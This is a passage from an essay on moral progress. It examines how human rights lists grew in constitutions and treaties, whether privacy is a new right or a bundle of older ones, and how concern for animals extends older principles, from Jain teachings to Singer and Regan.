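The fullest data come from national constitutions. In *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, Law and Versteeg (2011) coded the 729 constitutions that 188 countries had in force between 1946 and 2006. They reduced 237 features to an index of sixty yes-or-no entries, merging rights that overlapped. For instance, the secrecy of letters, the inviolability of the home and the protection of personal data became a single right to privacy. They counted a right only if the constitution mentioned it fairly explicitly, so a general right to "liberty" did not count as a ban on arbitrary arrest. Four of the sixty entries concern enforcement or related policies, and the other 56 are rights.

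The average constitution contained 19 of the 56 rights in 1946 and 33 in 2006. Some rights were already common in 1946, while others were rare then and spread later.

| Right | Share of constitutions, 1946 | Share of constitutions, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression or the press | 87% | 97% |
| Freedom of religion | 81% | 97% |
| Equality guarantees | 71% | 97% |
| Ban on arbitrary arrest and detention | 76% | 94% |
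| Women's rights | 35% | 91% |

Researchers who use other lists of rights get different totals. In *How many rights is enough* (2021), the political scientist Zachary Elkins and the law professor Tom Ginsburg use a list of 116 kinds of right and report an average of 48 in the constitutions now in force. Brunei's has two and Bolivia's has 88. The legal magazine JUSTICE gives an average of 22 rights in 1948 and 49 today. *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, published by Summary, Judgement, gives 20 in 1946 and 42 in 2016. All of these counts rose, by between 70 and 125 per cent.

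A longer list isn't always harder to state. Selecting 19 rights from a menu of 56 takes about 48.6 bits, which is log2 of C(56,19), the number of ways to choose 19 things from 56. Selecting 33 takes about 51.5 bits. The average list grew by nearly three-quarters, but specifying which rights were on it took only about three more bits, because once a constitution includes more than half the menu, listing the omissions is shorter than listing the rights it includes. Most of the elaboration is in the menu. People had to define consumers' rights, or the right to information about government, before a constitution could include or omit them.

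Law and Versteeg found another kind of compression. They could account for 90 per cent of the variation between constitutions with two numbers for each, one for how many rights it tends to include and one for how libertarian or statist it is. But this pattern concerns only which countries adopt which rights. Reconstructing a constitution from its two numbers would also require knowing where each of the sixty entries falls on the two scales, and those positions don't explain why anyone should value the rights.

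The spread of rights is also weak evidence of reflection, because governments have reasons to copy each other. Japan adopted a Western form of constitutional government in the late nineteenth century partly to win the respect of the Western powers, which soon gave up their special legal privileges there. Law and Versteeg think states still have similar incentives, especially if their international position is insecure. North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of religion even though its government imprisons pastors.

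Scholars disagree about how much international documents contributed. Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons (2013), in *Getting to Rights*, conclude that the Universal Declaration and its successors shaped the rights in national constitutions. Versteeg, in *Law versus Norms*, tracked the adoption of 103 rights over sixty-one years and found that ratifying treaties had only a limited effect. These findings are compatible if governments used the Declaration as a model whether or not they ratified later treaties.

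### Old rights for more people, and rights with new content

The law professor Eric Posner has compiled a list of the rights in the major treaties, and critics often quote his total of about 400. The ban on torture appears on the list five times: once for everyone, once in a treaty of its own, and once each for children, migrant workers and disabled people. The right to education is repeated in much the same way. Michael O'Flaherty, a former member of the UN committee that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, argued against Posner in openDemocracy's *Human rights law makes a difference* that most rights in the specialized treaties apply the rights in the two covenants to particular contexts.

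By this yardstick, these repetitions don't count as elaboration. If everyone has a right against torture, then children already have it, so a treaty that mentions children adds no new principle. Governments repeated themselves because many of them had claimed to protect everyone while leaving some people out. Elkins and Ginsburg see the same pattern in constitutions, where early drafters tended to promise equality in general terms and later ones name race, religion, gender and, most recently, sexual orientation.

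In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell classify this kind of change as better moral reasoning. In their view, extending basic rights to women and people of colour removed an inconsistency, or an arbitrary limit on a concept that people already used. But they consider the concept of a natural right, a moral entitlement that exists whether or not any law recognizes it, to be a new moral idea, without which there would have been nothing to extend. Their account therefore has one large addition followed by a long process of removing exceptions.

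The content of some rights has also changed. Equality, for example, has come to mean equal ability to exercise a right. The 2006 convention on disability requires "reasonable accommodation", which means adjusting a building, a job or a procedure so that a particular disabled person can use it on an equal basis with others. If a court can be reached only by stairs, a rule that demands identical treatment is satisfied even though a man in a wheelchair can't attend his own trial. Under the convention, refusing him a ramp can count as discrimination.

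Someone who already believed that people should be equally able to exercise their rights could conclude that buildings need ramps, because wheelchairs can't climb stairs. But the French legislators of 1789 proclaimed equality before the law, which doesn't require ramps. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also exempts adjustments that impose a "disproportionate or undue burden", so judges have to weigh access against cost in each case. Reasonable accommodation has elaborated the principle of equality and added an open-ended exception to it.

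### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Declaration, UNESCO asked thinkers around the world about the philosophical basis of human rights. The UNESCO Courier (2018) describes them as intellectuals, political leaders, theologians and social activists. A letter in the UN's files mentions contributions from Gandhi, Aldous Huxley, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga and the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. Humayun Kabir, an Indian poet and politician, replied that the time of separate civilizations with separate conceptions of human rights was over.

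In his introduction to the published replies, Maritain repeated a story about a meeting of a UNESCO national commission, where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought this was as it should be, because people could agree on practical conclusions while justifying them in incompatible ways. He himself believed that rights rest on natural law.

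UNESCO's inquiry did not provide the Declaration's philosophical foundation, though people sometimes say it did. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* calls it an effort that failed in its objectives and that later writers misread. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, judges UNESCO's contribution to the Declaration insignificant. Even *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, an admiring account of Maritain in Angelus News, acknowledges that he took no active part in the drafting. The agreement was also incomplete. In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration built on the values of Western Europe and America could not apply to all mankind.

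The agreement could also be shallow, since delegates could vote for the same words while meaning different things by them. Schabas examines the right to share in scientific progress, which the drafters included in the Declaration and again in the 1966 covenant. They argued about whether it protected the freedom of scientists or governed the purposes of science, and the Soviet Union wanted the text to require that research serve progressive aims.

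Still, proponents of simplification have to explain what Maritain's story describes. A Thomist, a Marxist and a liberal might each have a compact theory that yields much the same list of rights, but they would share only the list. Further reflection might persuade two of them to adopt the third's theory, but it might also lead each to revise the list to fit their own theory.

### One source or several

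The covenants name dignity as the source of human rights, but dignity seems to mean different things to different people. In France, bars once held contests in which customers threw a man of very short stature onto a mattress. A mayor banned one, and in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban, ruling that the contest violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man who was thrown, replied that he had consented, that he wore protective equipment and that the ban took away the job that gave him dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee sided with France in 2002. Dignity can mean a person's authority over his own life or a worth that even he may not waive, and choosing between these meanings requires a further premise.

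James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) gives human rights a more definite basis in personhood, the capacity to form a picture of a worthwhile life and pursue it. To exercise this capacity, people must be able to choose for themselves, others must not stop them, and they need a minimum of education and material support. From these requirements Griffin derives rights to autonomy, liberty and welfare, and most of the familiar list follows. He adds a second ground, which he calls practicalities, meaning facts about human nature and society that determine where each right begins and ends. He also rejects some of the rights on the list. For example, he rejects the covenant's right to the highest attainable standard of health, since people can be agents without it.

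The ban on torture is a good test of the derivation because hardly anyone wants to give it up. Griffin argues, roughly, that human agency deserves protection and that torture aims to destroy a person's ability to decide something and stick to the decision, so everyone has a right against torture. The claim about torture's aim is true of most torture used in interrogation, but the argument does not fully account for what people believe about torture in at least three ways.

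One is pain. A harmless drug that made a prisoner reveal his friends' names without suffering would defeat his will as thoroughly as electric shocks would, yet most people think the shocks are much worse. To explain the difference, we have to add that suffering matters in itself.

Infants raise another difficulty. The children's convention protects them from torture, but a newborn has no idea of a worthwhile life for a torturer to attack. Griffin accepts that infants therefore don't yet have human rights, although he holds that adults have serious duties towards them. Anyone who thinks a baby's right against torture is as strong as an adult's needs another premise, perhaps that potential agents have these rights too or that the rights don't rest on agency alone.

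The ban is also absolute, since the 1984 convention against torture allows no exceptions, even in war. If agency is valuable, an interrogator might claim to protect more of it by torturing one bomber to save a hundred passengers. A defender of the ban could answer that each person's agency should be respected rather than added up and maximized, or that officials allowed to torture in emergencies will soon start calling ordinary cases emergencies. The first answer relies on a moral principle that doesn't follow from personhood. The second is the kind of practical consideration that Griffin allows, but it makes the ban depend on how officials would behave.

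To match what people believe, the derivation has to include agency, suffering, some claim about infants and probably a limit on trade-offs. That is still shorter than a list of 400 rights, but it is no longer one principle, and deriving a different right would add other premises.

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) and earlier books, Martha Nussbaum lists ten things that people must be able to do or be, including living a life of normal length, having bodily health and integrity, using their imagination, forming attachments, playing and having some control over their surroundings. She argues that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in all ten, and that a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Nussbaum too appeals to a single idea, since she says that all ten belong to a life worthy of human dignity. But she arrives at the list by judging whether a life without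 each item would still be dignified, not by deducing it from the idea of dignity, and she leaves it open to revision.

Charles Beitz thinks the search for a foundation begins in the wrong place, so in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009) he starts from what governments, courts and activists do with human rights. In that practice, human rights protect urgent individual interests against the standard threats people face in modern states, and when a government fails to protect those interests, outsiders have a reason to act. Beitz's formula is short, but that is no evidence that the underlying values are few, because it refers to "urgent interests" in the plural and leaves people to work out what they are.

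The philosopher Michael Byron argues in *Human Rights* (2009) that each of the main philosophical justifications for human rights faces devastating objections, and he offers a pragmatic one in their place.

These disputes reflect a deeper disagreement over whether the treaties record moral beliefs at all. According to *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, the essential point of the law is to give effect to an underlying morality of human rights. Buchanan denies this in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), arguing that a legal right needs no matching moral right. A state might create a legal right to health care because it prevents epidemics, supports the economy and expresses people's equal status, even if no individual had a moral claim to all the care the law provides. If Buchanan is right, the number of treaty provisions reflects how many uses people have found for legal rights,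 which is only loosely related to how many things they value.

### Rights inflation and the reply

The worry that there are too many rights is older than Posner's count. In 1968 the lawyer Richard Bilder observed that in practice a claim became an international human right if the General Assembly said so. The legal scholar Philip Alston quoted him in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), warned that the Assembly's authority to do this was in serious danger, and proposed quality control for new rights. Two years later the Assembly adopted a resolution with five criteria, which the lawyer Mujib Jimoh lists. New rights should be consistent with existing ones, fundamental, sufficiently precise, capable of realistic and effective implementation, and able to attract broad international support.

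The criteria did not end the complaints. Mchangama and Verdirame, in *When Defending Liberty, Less Is More*, count 64 human rights agreements with 1,377 provisions and compare human rights to a currency in free fall. They give the rights to peace and to international solidarity as examples of what the term now covers. The objection is that a right is supposed to take priority over ordinary political aims, and that this priority disappears if most political aims become rights.

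One reply is that a fixed set of principles should produce new norms when circumstances change. In 1948 hardly anyone knew that burning coal could alter the climate. People who already accepted rights to life and health could later learn what heatwaves and polluted air do and infer, without acquiring any new value, that states must limit emissions. Judges have reasoned this way. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights relied on the right to respect for private and family life when it held that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, although the European Convention contains no right to a healthy environment. The International Court of Justice similarly called a healthy environment a precondition for other rights.

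The reply works better for some entries than others. One can test an entry by imagining that the relevant facts were different. If dirty air were harmless to people, few would demand clean air as a human right, so that part of the right to a healthy environment looks derived. Some people would still object to the damage to forests and rivers, but whether that concern is a separate value is a question about ecosystems rather than human rights. The reply works less well for the right to take part in cultural life. Even if people without music or festivals lived just as long and voted just as freely, many would still think that a government that banned both had wronged its people.

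### The four questions

In the texts, these rights came to cover far more people, mostly through the extension of old rules to new groups on equal terms. The share of constitutions that mention women's rights rose from 35 to 91 per cent in sixty years. It is harder to judge how much weight each person's rights carry. Officially everyone's rights count the same, but a state may exclude foreigners from voting and from some benefits, so citizenship still makes a difference that universal dignity doesn't explain.

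New kinds of consideration did appear. Poor relief had long been a matter of charity or public order in much of Europe, but the Declaration made subsistence a right. Reasonable accommodation added a requirement that treating everyone identically could not meet. The environmental right, however, is mostly a derived norm insofar as it protects people's health.

The ideas people dropped are easy to miss because nobody lists them. The Declaration rejected, at least in principle, the old assumption that a ruler's treatment of his own subjects is no other state's business. Its second article rules out distinctions of birth, which many legal systems had treated as a proper basis for privilege. Law and Versteeg found that a few rights became less common in constitutions, including the right to bear arms and protection for fetuses. These declines don't look like the pruning Ngo describes, in which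 people drop a value because it doesn't fit the rest. Many people still hold both values strongly and defend them as rights.

A principle of personhood yields much of the list, but relying on it alone means giving up the equal standing of infants, the special badness of pain and the covenant's right to health. Griffin is willing to give up most of these, but the governments that wrote the treaties, and probably most of the people who rely on them, are not.

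## Privacy: a new right or a bundle of old ones

In Law and Versteeg's count, the single right to privacy covers letters, homes and personal data. Lawmakers began to protect these at different times, and it isn't obvious that a single value lies behind them. Privacy is therefore a good test of whether a concern that looks new is a new base principle. Lawyers have defended it as a right since 1890, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether it is more than a bundle of older rights.

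### The right to be let alone

By the 1880s cameras could photograph people who weren't posing, and American newspapers were filling columns with gossip about private families. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis asked whether existing law already offered a remedy. They found that libel law didn't help, because it protects a person's reputation, and an accurate newspaper account of a man's home life can make him miserable without damaging his reputation.

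Property law looked like a more promising basis for privacy, since courts already stopped people from publishing other people's private papers. Warren and Brandeis imagined a man who writes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife one day. Nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish the entry, or even the fact it records. But the entry has no literary value and he never meant to sell it, so a court that stopped publication could hardly be protecting an asset. In 1849 an English court stopped a publisher from issuing even a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, though copyright would not have prevented this.

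Contract law failed for a different reason. A photographer who sells copies of a customer's portrait breaks an implied agreement with her, but a stranger who photographs her secretly has made no agreement with her.

Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had already been protecting "inviolate personality" under the name of property, so judges needed no new principle to stop secret photography. This is systematization in Ngo's sense, because several older rules became special cases of a broader one. On their account, the new right protected an old value. They had a practical motive for this claim, since judges would rather apply an old principle than invent one.

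### How the word spread

American courts accepted the idea over the following decades. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted their decisions into four kinds of wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* lists as intruding on someone's seclusion, disclosing embarrassing facts about them, showing them in a false light, and using their likeness for gain.

Protection against the state moved away from property more slowly. Human Rights Watch's *privacy in age of surveillance* recounts the Olmstead case of 1928, in which the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from an unauthorized wiretap. The agents had tapped the wires without entering the defendants' premises. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented and called the right to be let alone "the most comprehensive of rights". In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court ruled that agents had carried out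 a search by using a microphone fixed to the outside of a public telephone booth. Judges have since asked whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", regardless of who owned the place.

Meanwhile, "privacy" had acquired another meaning. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of a Planned Parenthood director and a Yale doctor who had advised married couples on contraception, on the basis of a right to privacy. The Court extended that right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew the extension in 2022. The philosopher William Parent and others think the Court should have called this a right to liberty, because a state that punishes a couple for using contraceptives restricts their liberty even if nobody spies on them.

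The word "privacy" entered international law almost by accident. *How the Right to Privacy Became a Human Right* (Diggelmann and Cleis, 2014) traces it through the drafts of the Universal Declaration. An early outline listed "privacy" fifth among the things to be protected. The French jurist René Cassin began one draft with "private life", but his next protected only reputation and the privacy of the home and of letters. In May 1948 the drafting committee removed the word altogether, and the Australian delegate called the competing texts "very similar". The Commission on Human Rights then adopted a Chinese proposal that put privacy first. The records contain no reason for any of these changes. No national constitution then contained a general right to privacy, although many protected the home and correspondence. Diggelmann and Cleis think the drafters saw the changes as editorial. If so,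 the addition of a right to the list is poor evidence that anyone had reflected on it.

Europeans later split the right to privacy in two. A Council of Europe convention set rules for computerized personal data in 1981. Two years later Germany's constitutional court, ruling on a census, reasoned that people who can't tell who knows what about them will hesitate to act freely. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, has one article on private and family life and a separate one on the protection of personal data. A policeman who peers through a bedroom window and writes nothing down violates only the first. A credit agency that records a paid debt as unpaid hasn't spied on anyone, but data-protection law lets the debtor see the record and have it corrected.

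The German court's reasoning suggests that data protection is largely derived from liberty, once governments and companies keep large files. The right to correct a record seems to follow from ordinary fairness. Commerce also played a part, since the EU's 1995 data directive was meant to ease cross-border trade as well as protect people.

### Thomson's reduction

In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that other rights already cover everything a right to privacy would protect. In one of her examples, a man keeps a pornographic picture in a wall safe, and a snooper looks at it with an X-ray device. Thomson held that the snooper violates the man's property rights, because owning a thing includes being entitled to stop others from looking at it. If the snooper points the device at the man himself, he violates the man's right not to be looked at, which is one of the rights people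 have over their own persons. The man waives this right when he walks down the street but not when he is at home. Someone who uses an amplifier to hear a couple's quiet quarrel likewise violates their right not to be listened to.

Thomson's simplifying hypothesis is that every right in the privacy cluster also belongs to some other cluster. On this view, according to Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, people have a right to privacy because they have property rights and rights over their persons, not the other way around. If Thomson is right, a society that already recognizes those rights can adopt the word "privacy" without adding anything to its morality.

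Thomson also named a case that could refute the hypothesis, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*. Acquaintances share very personal gossip about someone, all of it learned innocently and without betraying a confidence. No right over property or the person seems to cover this. She answered that gossip violates no right. Similarly, she held that press freedom outweighs any right not to be caused distress, so on her view the Victorian families whom Warren and Brandeis wanted to protect would have had no claim.

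### A harmless watcher

Suppose a hiker spends a night in a mountain hut that a walking club leaves open to everyone. She draws the curtains, cries and dances. A man on the public hillside watches her by telescope through a gap in the curtains. He takes no pictures, tells nobody and dies a week later, and she never finds out. She owns neither the hut nor the curtains, he hasn't touched her, and she suffers no distress. Most people would still say he wronged her.

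Thomson can agree, since the hiker waived her right not to be looked at on the path but not behind the curtains. However, this answer weakens Thomson's reduction of privacy to other rights. People would recognize rights to property and to freedom from assault even if they didn't care about privacy. The main reason to believe in a general right not to be looked at is to explain cases like this, so the reduction replaces one right on the list with another.

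Thomas Scanlon made a related objection the same year. He said he had an interest in not being looked at when he didn't want to be, but no general right against it, because such a right would be too broad for any workable system. But people do have special interests in being free from certain intrusions, he argued, and each society protects those interests by marking out zones. He thought it mattered less where the boundaries fall than that "some system of limits to observation should be generally understood and observed". On this view, the curtains mark a zone no matter who owns the hut. Annabelle Lever (2012) similarly argues against Thomson that collective ownership sometimes promotes privacy, so claims to privacy can't be reduced to claims of ownership.

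Scanlon's account has its own difficulty with the hiker. The point of a zone is that people inside it needn't watch for observers, and she wasn't watching for any. Scanlon could reply that she relied on a convention that the man broke. But a student in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2018* (2018) noticed that a snooper who sees something private does something worse than one who sees nothing, although both have breached the same zone.

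James Rachels explains that difference better in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975). He thought that privacy serves several interests, one of which everybody has, including people with nothing embarrassing to hide. We keep up different relationships by showing different sides of ourselves to a spouse, a friend and an employer, and we can do so only if we control who sees what. The man saw things that the hiker might show to a close friend or to nobody. Rachels's account is weakest if, as stipulated, the man dies unknown to her, because he then distorts none of her relationships.

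The philosopher Stanley Benn connected privacy with respect for persons, and his idea fits this case best. The hiker acted on the belief that she was alone, and the man knowingly left her mistaken while he used her as a spectacle. That can be disrespectful even if it does no harm. But we learn from local convention, not from the idea of respect, that looking through curtains is an insult and looking at a street performer is not. If Benn is right, privacy is a derived norm after all, based on respect for persons, which is close to Warren and Brandeis's "inviolate personality", and it needs many conventions to give it content.

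### One word for many harms

Other scholars have divided privacy up instead of reducing it. In *Understanding Privacy* (2008), the law professor Daniel Solove lists things people call privacy violations: a newspaper names a rape victim, the government points a heat sensor at a house, and a company sells a list of five million elderly incontinent women. He says that these share no essence, only family resemblances, as relatives may look alike without all having the same nose. Courts that look for a single essence either confuse different harms or miss some.

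Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) was meant to replace Prosser's four wrongs. TIME's *What Is 'Privacy'* reproduces its sixteen categories under four headings: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. These sixteen harms may rest on fewer basic principles. Blackmail and breach of confidence are old wrongs, and careless storage of records is wrong because it exposes people to thieves. Aggregation, which means combining scattered facts, is less familiar. A woman may tell one shop about her vitamins and another about her unscented soap, and a company that buys both records may infer that she is pregnant. She gave up each fact willingly, but the company has learned something she was entitled to withhold, so the old interest in choosing what to reveal explains the wrong.

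Solove and Thomson agree that privacy isn't one thing. Thomson concluded that the idea explained nothing, while Solove thinks lawmakers need a more detailed account of it to see what is going wrong.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum 2004) offers a single rule, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. In a doctor's surgery, for example, it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). The rule is short, but the norms it refers to take longer to state. Five kinds of information and six kinds of recipient make thirty pairs, and a separate yes or no for each takes thirty bits. Knowing the purpose of each setting reduces that number, since anyone who knows what medicine is for can work out why a doctor needs a patient's history.

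Unlike Thomson's account, Helen Nissenbaum's rule also covers surveillance in public places, which she argues can violate privacy. On Thomson's account, a man in the street has waived his right not to be looked at, so a thousand cameras that follow him all day would seem to wrong him no more than a thousand passers-by. Anyone who thinks the cameras are worse has to add that judgement to Thomson's account.

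### Before there was a name

People worried about prying long before 1890. The Mishnah, a compilation of Jewish law from about 200 CE, forbids a householder to open a window opposite his neighbour's in a shared courtyard, and the rabbis of the Talmud debated whether being seen is itself a kind of damage. The Qur'an tells believers not to enter other people's houses without permission. The Hippocratic oath binds doctors to secrecy. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone listed eavesdropping as a public nuisance, though he described eavesdroppers as people who use what they hear to spread slander.

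The rabbis' debate is the closest precedent for the hiker's case because it concerns only being seen. If some ancient jurists treated that as an injury, the complaint is old. Nineteenth-century lawyers separated it from houses and courtyards and gave it a general name.

Older ideas of privacy often protected the household rather than the people in it. In 1868 North Carolina's supreme court declined to punish a man who had whipped his wife, because it did not want to expose family life to public view. Feminist critics, most famously the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, have objected that privacy still hides abuse. Anita Allen replies that harm done in private is no reason to reject privacy altogether, since without it the state could examine everything people do at home.

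### Brain data

Devices that measure brain activity have recently led to calls for "mental privacy". In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 its supreme court ordered Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. A California law that took effect in 2025 added neural data to the state's list of sensitive personal information, and Connecticut made a similar change effective July 2026. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

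The new rules on neural data apply an old norm to a new technology rather than introduce a new value. Warren and Brandeis had already written that each person may ordinarily decide how far to communicate "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to others. They had no reason to discuss unexpressed thoughts, because nobody could get at them. Lawmakers have not agreed on where these rules belong. Chile put its amendment beside the right to physical and psychological integrity, separate from its clause on private life, while the American states with such rules put theirs in consumer law. California's definition also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a guess about someone's mood counts as neural data if it comes from a headset but not if it comes from their typing.

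### The four questions

The scope of the right to privacy changed as it passed from households to the individuals in them, including wives whom household privacy had left unprotected. American courts likewise extended the right to contraception from married couples to single people in 1972. The weight of the right to privacy varies with a person's position. Warren and Brandeis would have let a newspaper report that a candidate for Congress can't spell, but not that a private citizen can't.

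Privacy was mostly an old kind of consideration, since people had objected to prying for many centuries. Data protection is a better candidate for a new one, because its rules apply even where nobody has pried, but most of those rules follow from liberty and fairness.

Judges and lawmakers in many countries no longer treat the household as immune from outside interference, and American judges no longer require a trespass to count eavesdropping as a search. Nothing suggests that people have stopped valuing property or the home.

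Respect for persons can serve as the base principle and requires people to give up few of their judgements, but almost everything specific about privacy then has to come from conventions, which differ between societies and change with each new device. Thomson's principles are more definite, but few people seem willing to accept all three of these implications: that gossip wrongs nobody, that constant tracking in public is no worse than being seen, and that people have a general right not to be looked at.

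## Animals: extending an old principle to new beings

Privacy was largely an old concern under a new name. Concern for animals is older still, although people often date it to the 1970s or, at the earliest, to Victorian charities. More than two thousand years ago, Indian teachers argued that animals dislike pain just as people do. If that is the whole argument, reformers have only applied one old principle to more beings, and the case for simplification is even stronger here than with abolition. That depends on how much an animal's pain counts, and on whether people can wrong animals without hurting them.

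### Jains, Ashoka and Porphyry

Jainism is an Indian religion whose followers try not to injure any living being. In the *Acaranga Sutra* (translated by Jacobi, 1884), which tradition dates to the fifth century BCE, some priests and ascetics claim that there is nothing wrong with killing or tormenting living things. The Jain teachers ask them whether they find pain pleasant or unpleasant. Once they admit that it is unpleasant, the teachers universalize the answer by replying that all other living beings find pain unpleasant too.

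Jains rank living things by the number of their senses, and believe that killing a cow, which has five, brings worse karma than killing an insect. Householders may harm plants, which have only the sense of touch, while monks try to spare even those. Jains also hold that violence mainly damages the soul of the person who commits it, which gives them a reason to avoid it apart from the animal's pain.

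Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BCE and devoted himself to Buddhism after a bloody war of conquest, made concern for animals official policy. In his first rock edict, translated in Dhammika's *The Edicts of King Asoka*, he forbids slaughter and sacrifice. He reports that his cooks used to kill hundreds of thousands of animals a day and now kill two peacocks and occasionally a deer. In the second edict he provides medical care for animals as well as people. A later pillar edict, from the twenty-sixth year of his reign, is much more detailed. Ashoka lists parrots, bats, tortoises and other creatures that nobody may kill, along with "all the quadrupeds which are neither useful nor edible". He protects nursing ewes and sows, and names the days on which nobody may sell fish or castrate bulls. The principle took one line, but Ashoka needed many rules to apply it to people who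 ate meat and ploughed with oxen.

The Greek philosopher Porphyry wrote the fullest ancient defence of vegetarianism in the third century CE. He was answering the Stoics, who held that people owe justice only to beings that can reason. If justice covered animals, the Stoics argued, people would have to act unjustly every day or give up farming and live like beasts. Porphyry replied that people need plants but not meat, and that animals, unlike plants, feel pain and fear. He added that many humans live by their senses without using reason. Since people owe justice to those humans, he argued, it is absurd to deny it to the ox that ploughs for them.

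Philosophers now call this the argument from species overlap. In *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality* (2022), the argument is that any morally relevant trait that all humans have, such as the ability to feel pain, is also found in some animals, and any trait that only humans have, such as the ability to solve hard mathematical problems, is missing in some humans.

Scholars disagree about what Porphyry believed. On the usual reading, he accepted the Stoic rule and argued that animals are rational enough to qualify. Others think he was only showing the Stoics what followed from their own theory. Sirkel (2021), in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals*, concludes that Porphyry did think animals partly rational, but that he understood justice as restraint towards anything that does no harm, perhaps even plants. He objected to eating meat partly because animals can suffer,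 but also because he thought it harms the philosopher by stirring up desires that distract him from contemplation.

### Bentham, Martin's Act and the laws on sentience

In 1776 the English clergyman Humphrey Primatt wrote that pain is pain, whether a man or a beast feels it. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dietler argued in 1787 that if animals have no rights because they cannot claim them, then children have none either. Two years later Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, made both points in a footnote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He noted that the French had already recognized that a black skin is no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day think the same about the number of legs. He observed that a grown horse is more rational than a month-old baby, but argued that what mattered was whether animals can suffer.

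Bentham did not object to eating animals. He believed that they do not dread their death in advance, and that a butcher usually kills them more quickly than nature would.

In 1822 the Irish MP Richard Martin persuaded Parliament to pass a law against cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep. Magistrates could fine anyone who beat or ill-treated them. The law left out dogs and cats, and courts held that "cattle" did not include bulls, so bull-baiting remained legal until Parliament banned it in 1835. Martin, William Wilberforce and others founded the society that became the RSPCA in 1824.

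Lawmakers have since moved from lists of useful animals towards the general category of sentient animals. In the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, European Union member states agreed to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as "sentient beings", while respecting religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers all vertebrates, and ministers added octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters after a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence that these animals can suffer. The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have given proper regard to animal welfare. Parliament widened the range of animals that ministers must consider without specifying how much regard is proper.

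More recent measures are piecemeal. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on the first common rules for breeding and tracing dogs and cats. In December Poland banned fur farming, giving existing farms until the end of 2033 to close. That month the British government also published a strategy for England, in which it promised to move away from hen cages and sow crates and called boiling lobsters alive an unacceptable way to kill them. In January 2026 it began consulting on ending the use of hen cages by 2032.

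### Singer's argument

Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) gave Bentham's footnote the form of an argument. It has three steps and a conclusion.

1. Like interests count alike, whoever has them. People who say that all humans are equal can't mean that all humans are equally strong or clever, since they plainly aren't. Singer thinks they must mean that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration.
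2. A being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because it has none. A mouse has an interest in avoiding the same kick.
3. The boundary of the species is arbitrary. Racists give extra weight to the interests of their own race, and Singer thinks people who favour their own species make the same mistake, which he calls speciesism, a term he took from the psychologist Richard Ryder. The species-overlap argument blocks the obvious reply that humans are special because they reason or talk.
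4. Therefore, if a pig and a person suffer equally, their suffering matters equally.

The conclusion does not require people to treat pigs and humans the same way. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But Singer holds that a blow hard enough to hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby would be equally wrong, other things being equal. He also thinks some killings are worse than others, because a being that plans for its future loses more by dying.

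Most people already accept that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, but they apply this rule fully only to humans and partly to pets. Singer's view simplifies their values by removing the exception for animals.

Critics attack the third step. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that preferring humans is unlike racism. Racists rarely offer "he's white" as a complete reason and usually go on to make false claims about other races, whereas people give "she's a human being" as a reason every day without adding anything. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued that rights belong to humans because humans are the kind of being that can act morally, even if some individuals cannot. Singer replies that people normally judge an individual by her own abilities, not by those typical of her group. Cohen's view also makes morality more complicated, since it needs a rule about which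 kinds matter and why. Williams's view needs no further premise, but it still makes an exception for humans.

### Accounts that need more principles

Tom Regan agreed with Singer that factory farms are wrong, but for a different reason. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that Singer treats individuals as containers for pleasure and pain, so that enough pleasure for diners could in principle justify painless slaughter. Regan held that every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of its future and a welfare of its own, has equal inherent value. In his view, nobody may use such a being merely as a means, whatever the benefits. He was confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify and recommended caution about other animals.

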